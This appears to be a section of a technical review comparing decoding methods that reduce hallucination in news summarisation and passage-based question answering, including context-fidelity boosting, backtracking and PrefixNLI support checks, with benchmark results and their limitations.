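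*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, April 2026) adds a bonus δ to the raw score of every token that occurs in the source, before the model converts scores into probabilities. This multiplies the odds of a source token against a token not in the source by e^δ, or about 2.7 when δ is 1. In the simplest version, the bonus is fixed. A second version sets it once per document, based on how far the model's first predictions with and without the source diverge. The third also gives more of the bonus to source tokens that receive more attention or are closer in meaning to the rest of the source.

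On XSum with Llama 3 8B, the FactKB score was 66.3 with the fixed bonus, 66.9 with the version set for each document and 55.3 with the most elaborate one, compared with 45.8 for context-aware decoding and 42.8 for AdaCAD. The paper's main tables have no scores for ordinary decoding, so they don't show how much any of the methods helped. AdaCAD did worse than context-aware decoding on both news datasets, whereas in *CoCoA* it did better. The two studies used different models and measures, and the present one drew tokens at random, which favours methods that concentrate probability.

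Three annotators rated 100 news summaries and 100 answers from altered passages. They gave the most elaborate version an average of 4.31 out of 5 for faithfulness, compared with 3.82 for context-aware decoding, and found the two about equally fluent.

Rewarding every source word makes copying more likely by design. It also disadvantages correct words that the article doesn't contain, such as "Cameron", which would receive no bonus although it depends strongly on the source. The bonus is often too weak to override what the model learned firmly in training. On questions with altered passages, Llama 3 8B answered about 35% correctly with the fixed bonus and 86.5% with AdaCAD.

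### Going back, or checking support at each step

Sometimes the mistake comes before the unsupported word. If a summary begins "I live in" and the source doesn't name a place, any natural continuation will be invented. The backtracking method of Liu, Wan and colleagues looks for these cases without using a prior. In summaries with marked hallucinations, FLAN-T5 gave the first unsupported token an average probability of about 0.2, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for other tokens. The method therefore rejects any token whose probability is below 0.2 and tries another. If no acceptable token remains, it deletes the previous token too, so that "I live in" can become "I live with my dog".

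When FLAN-T5 chose the most probable token, backtracking raised its AlignScore on CNN/DailyMail from 0.840 to 0.869. A stricter version, which also rejects tokens unlike any word in the source, reached 0.884. LLaMA's gains were smaller, from 0.750 to 0.753 with backtracking and 0.759 with the stricter version. A low-probability threshold can't catch an error to which the model gives a high probability, such as a wrong nationality that it strongly associates with a name. The stricter version can also remove true information. It deleted "United" from the football club name "Scunthorpe United" because the article used only "Scunthorpe".

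Harary, Hirsch and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixNLI*, instead trained a small model to estimate the probability s that the source supports an unfinished summary. At each step, the method applies this model to the summary so far plus a candidate token. If s is below 0.5, it lowers the token's score by adding the negative term λ log(s/(1 − s)). It leaves other tokens' scores unchanged, so a word that the summariser could have predicted without the source isn't penalised if the source supports it.

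The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that MiniCheck, another model for checking support, accepted on XSum.

| Llama model | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7 | 70.1 | 74.8 |
| 3 billion parameters | 76.2 | – | 82.4 |
| 8 billion parameters | 81.5 | – | 87.0 |

MiniCheck may favour the support check because it does much the same job as the small model, but GPT-4.1 also ranked the support check's summaries above those from ordinary decoding at all three model sizes. For the smallest model, context-aware decoding reduced ROUGE-L from 14.4 to 12.4, compared with 13.6 for the support check. It left a measure of fluency almost unchanged.

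### Gains on current models

The newest tests still find that these methods clearly help in question answering when a passage contradicts what the model learned. The combined rule in *Two Views, Two Strengths* also worked on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 without new settings. For news summaries, there is only weak evidence that plain context-aware decoding helps current models, and methods that vary the correction or check for support get better results. None of these studies applied its method to the largest commercial models, which usually don't show complete predictions.

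Penalising the prior may also help less as models improve. Most of the summary hallucinations that *HALoGEN* found in its high-utility models were mistakes about the source, and some of those are probably like BART's claim that Charlotte Dujardin would retire. The article made that claim more probable, so a rule that rewards dependence on the source would make the model even more likely to produce it.

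Choosing a larger model may help more than changing the decoding method. In tests by Harary's team, context-aware decoding improved the 1-billion-parameter Llama by 3.4 points on XSum, while moving to the 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary decoding added 9.5. The larger model was also faster, taking 3.1 seconds per summary compared with 13.3 for the smaller model with context-aware decoding.
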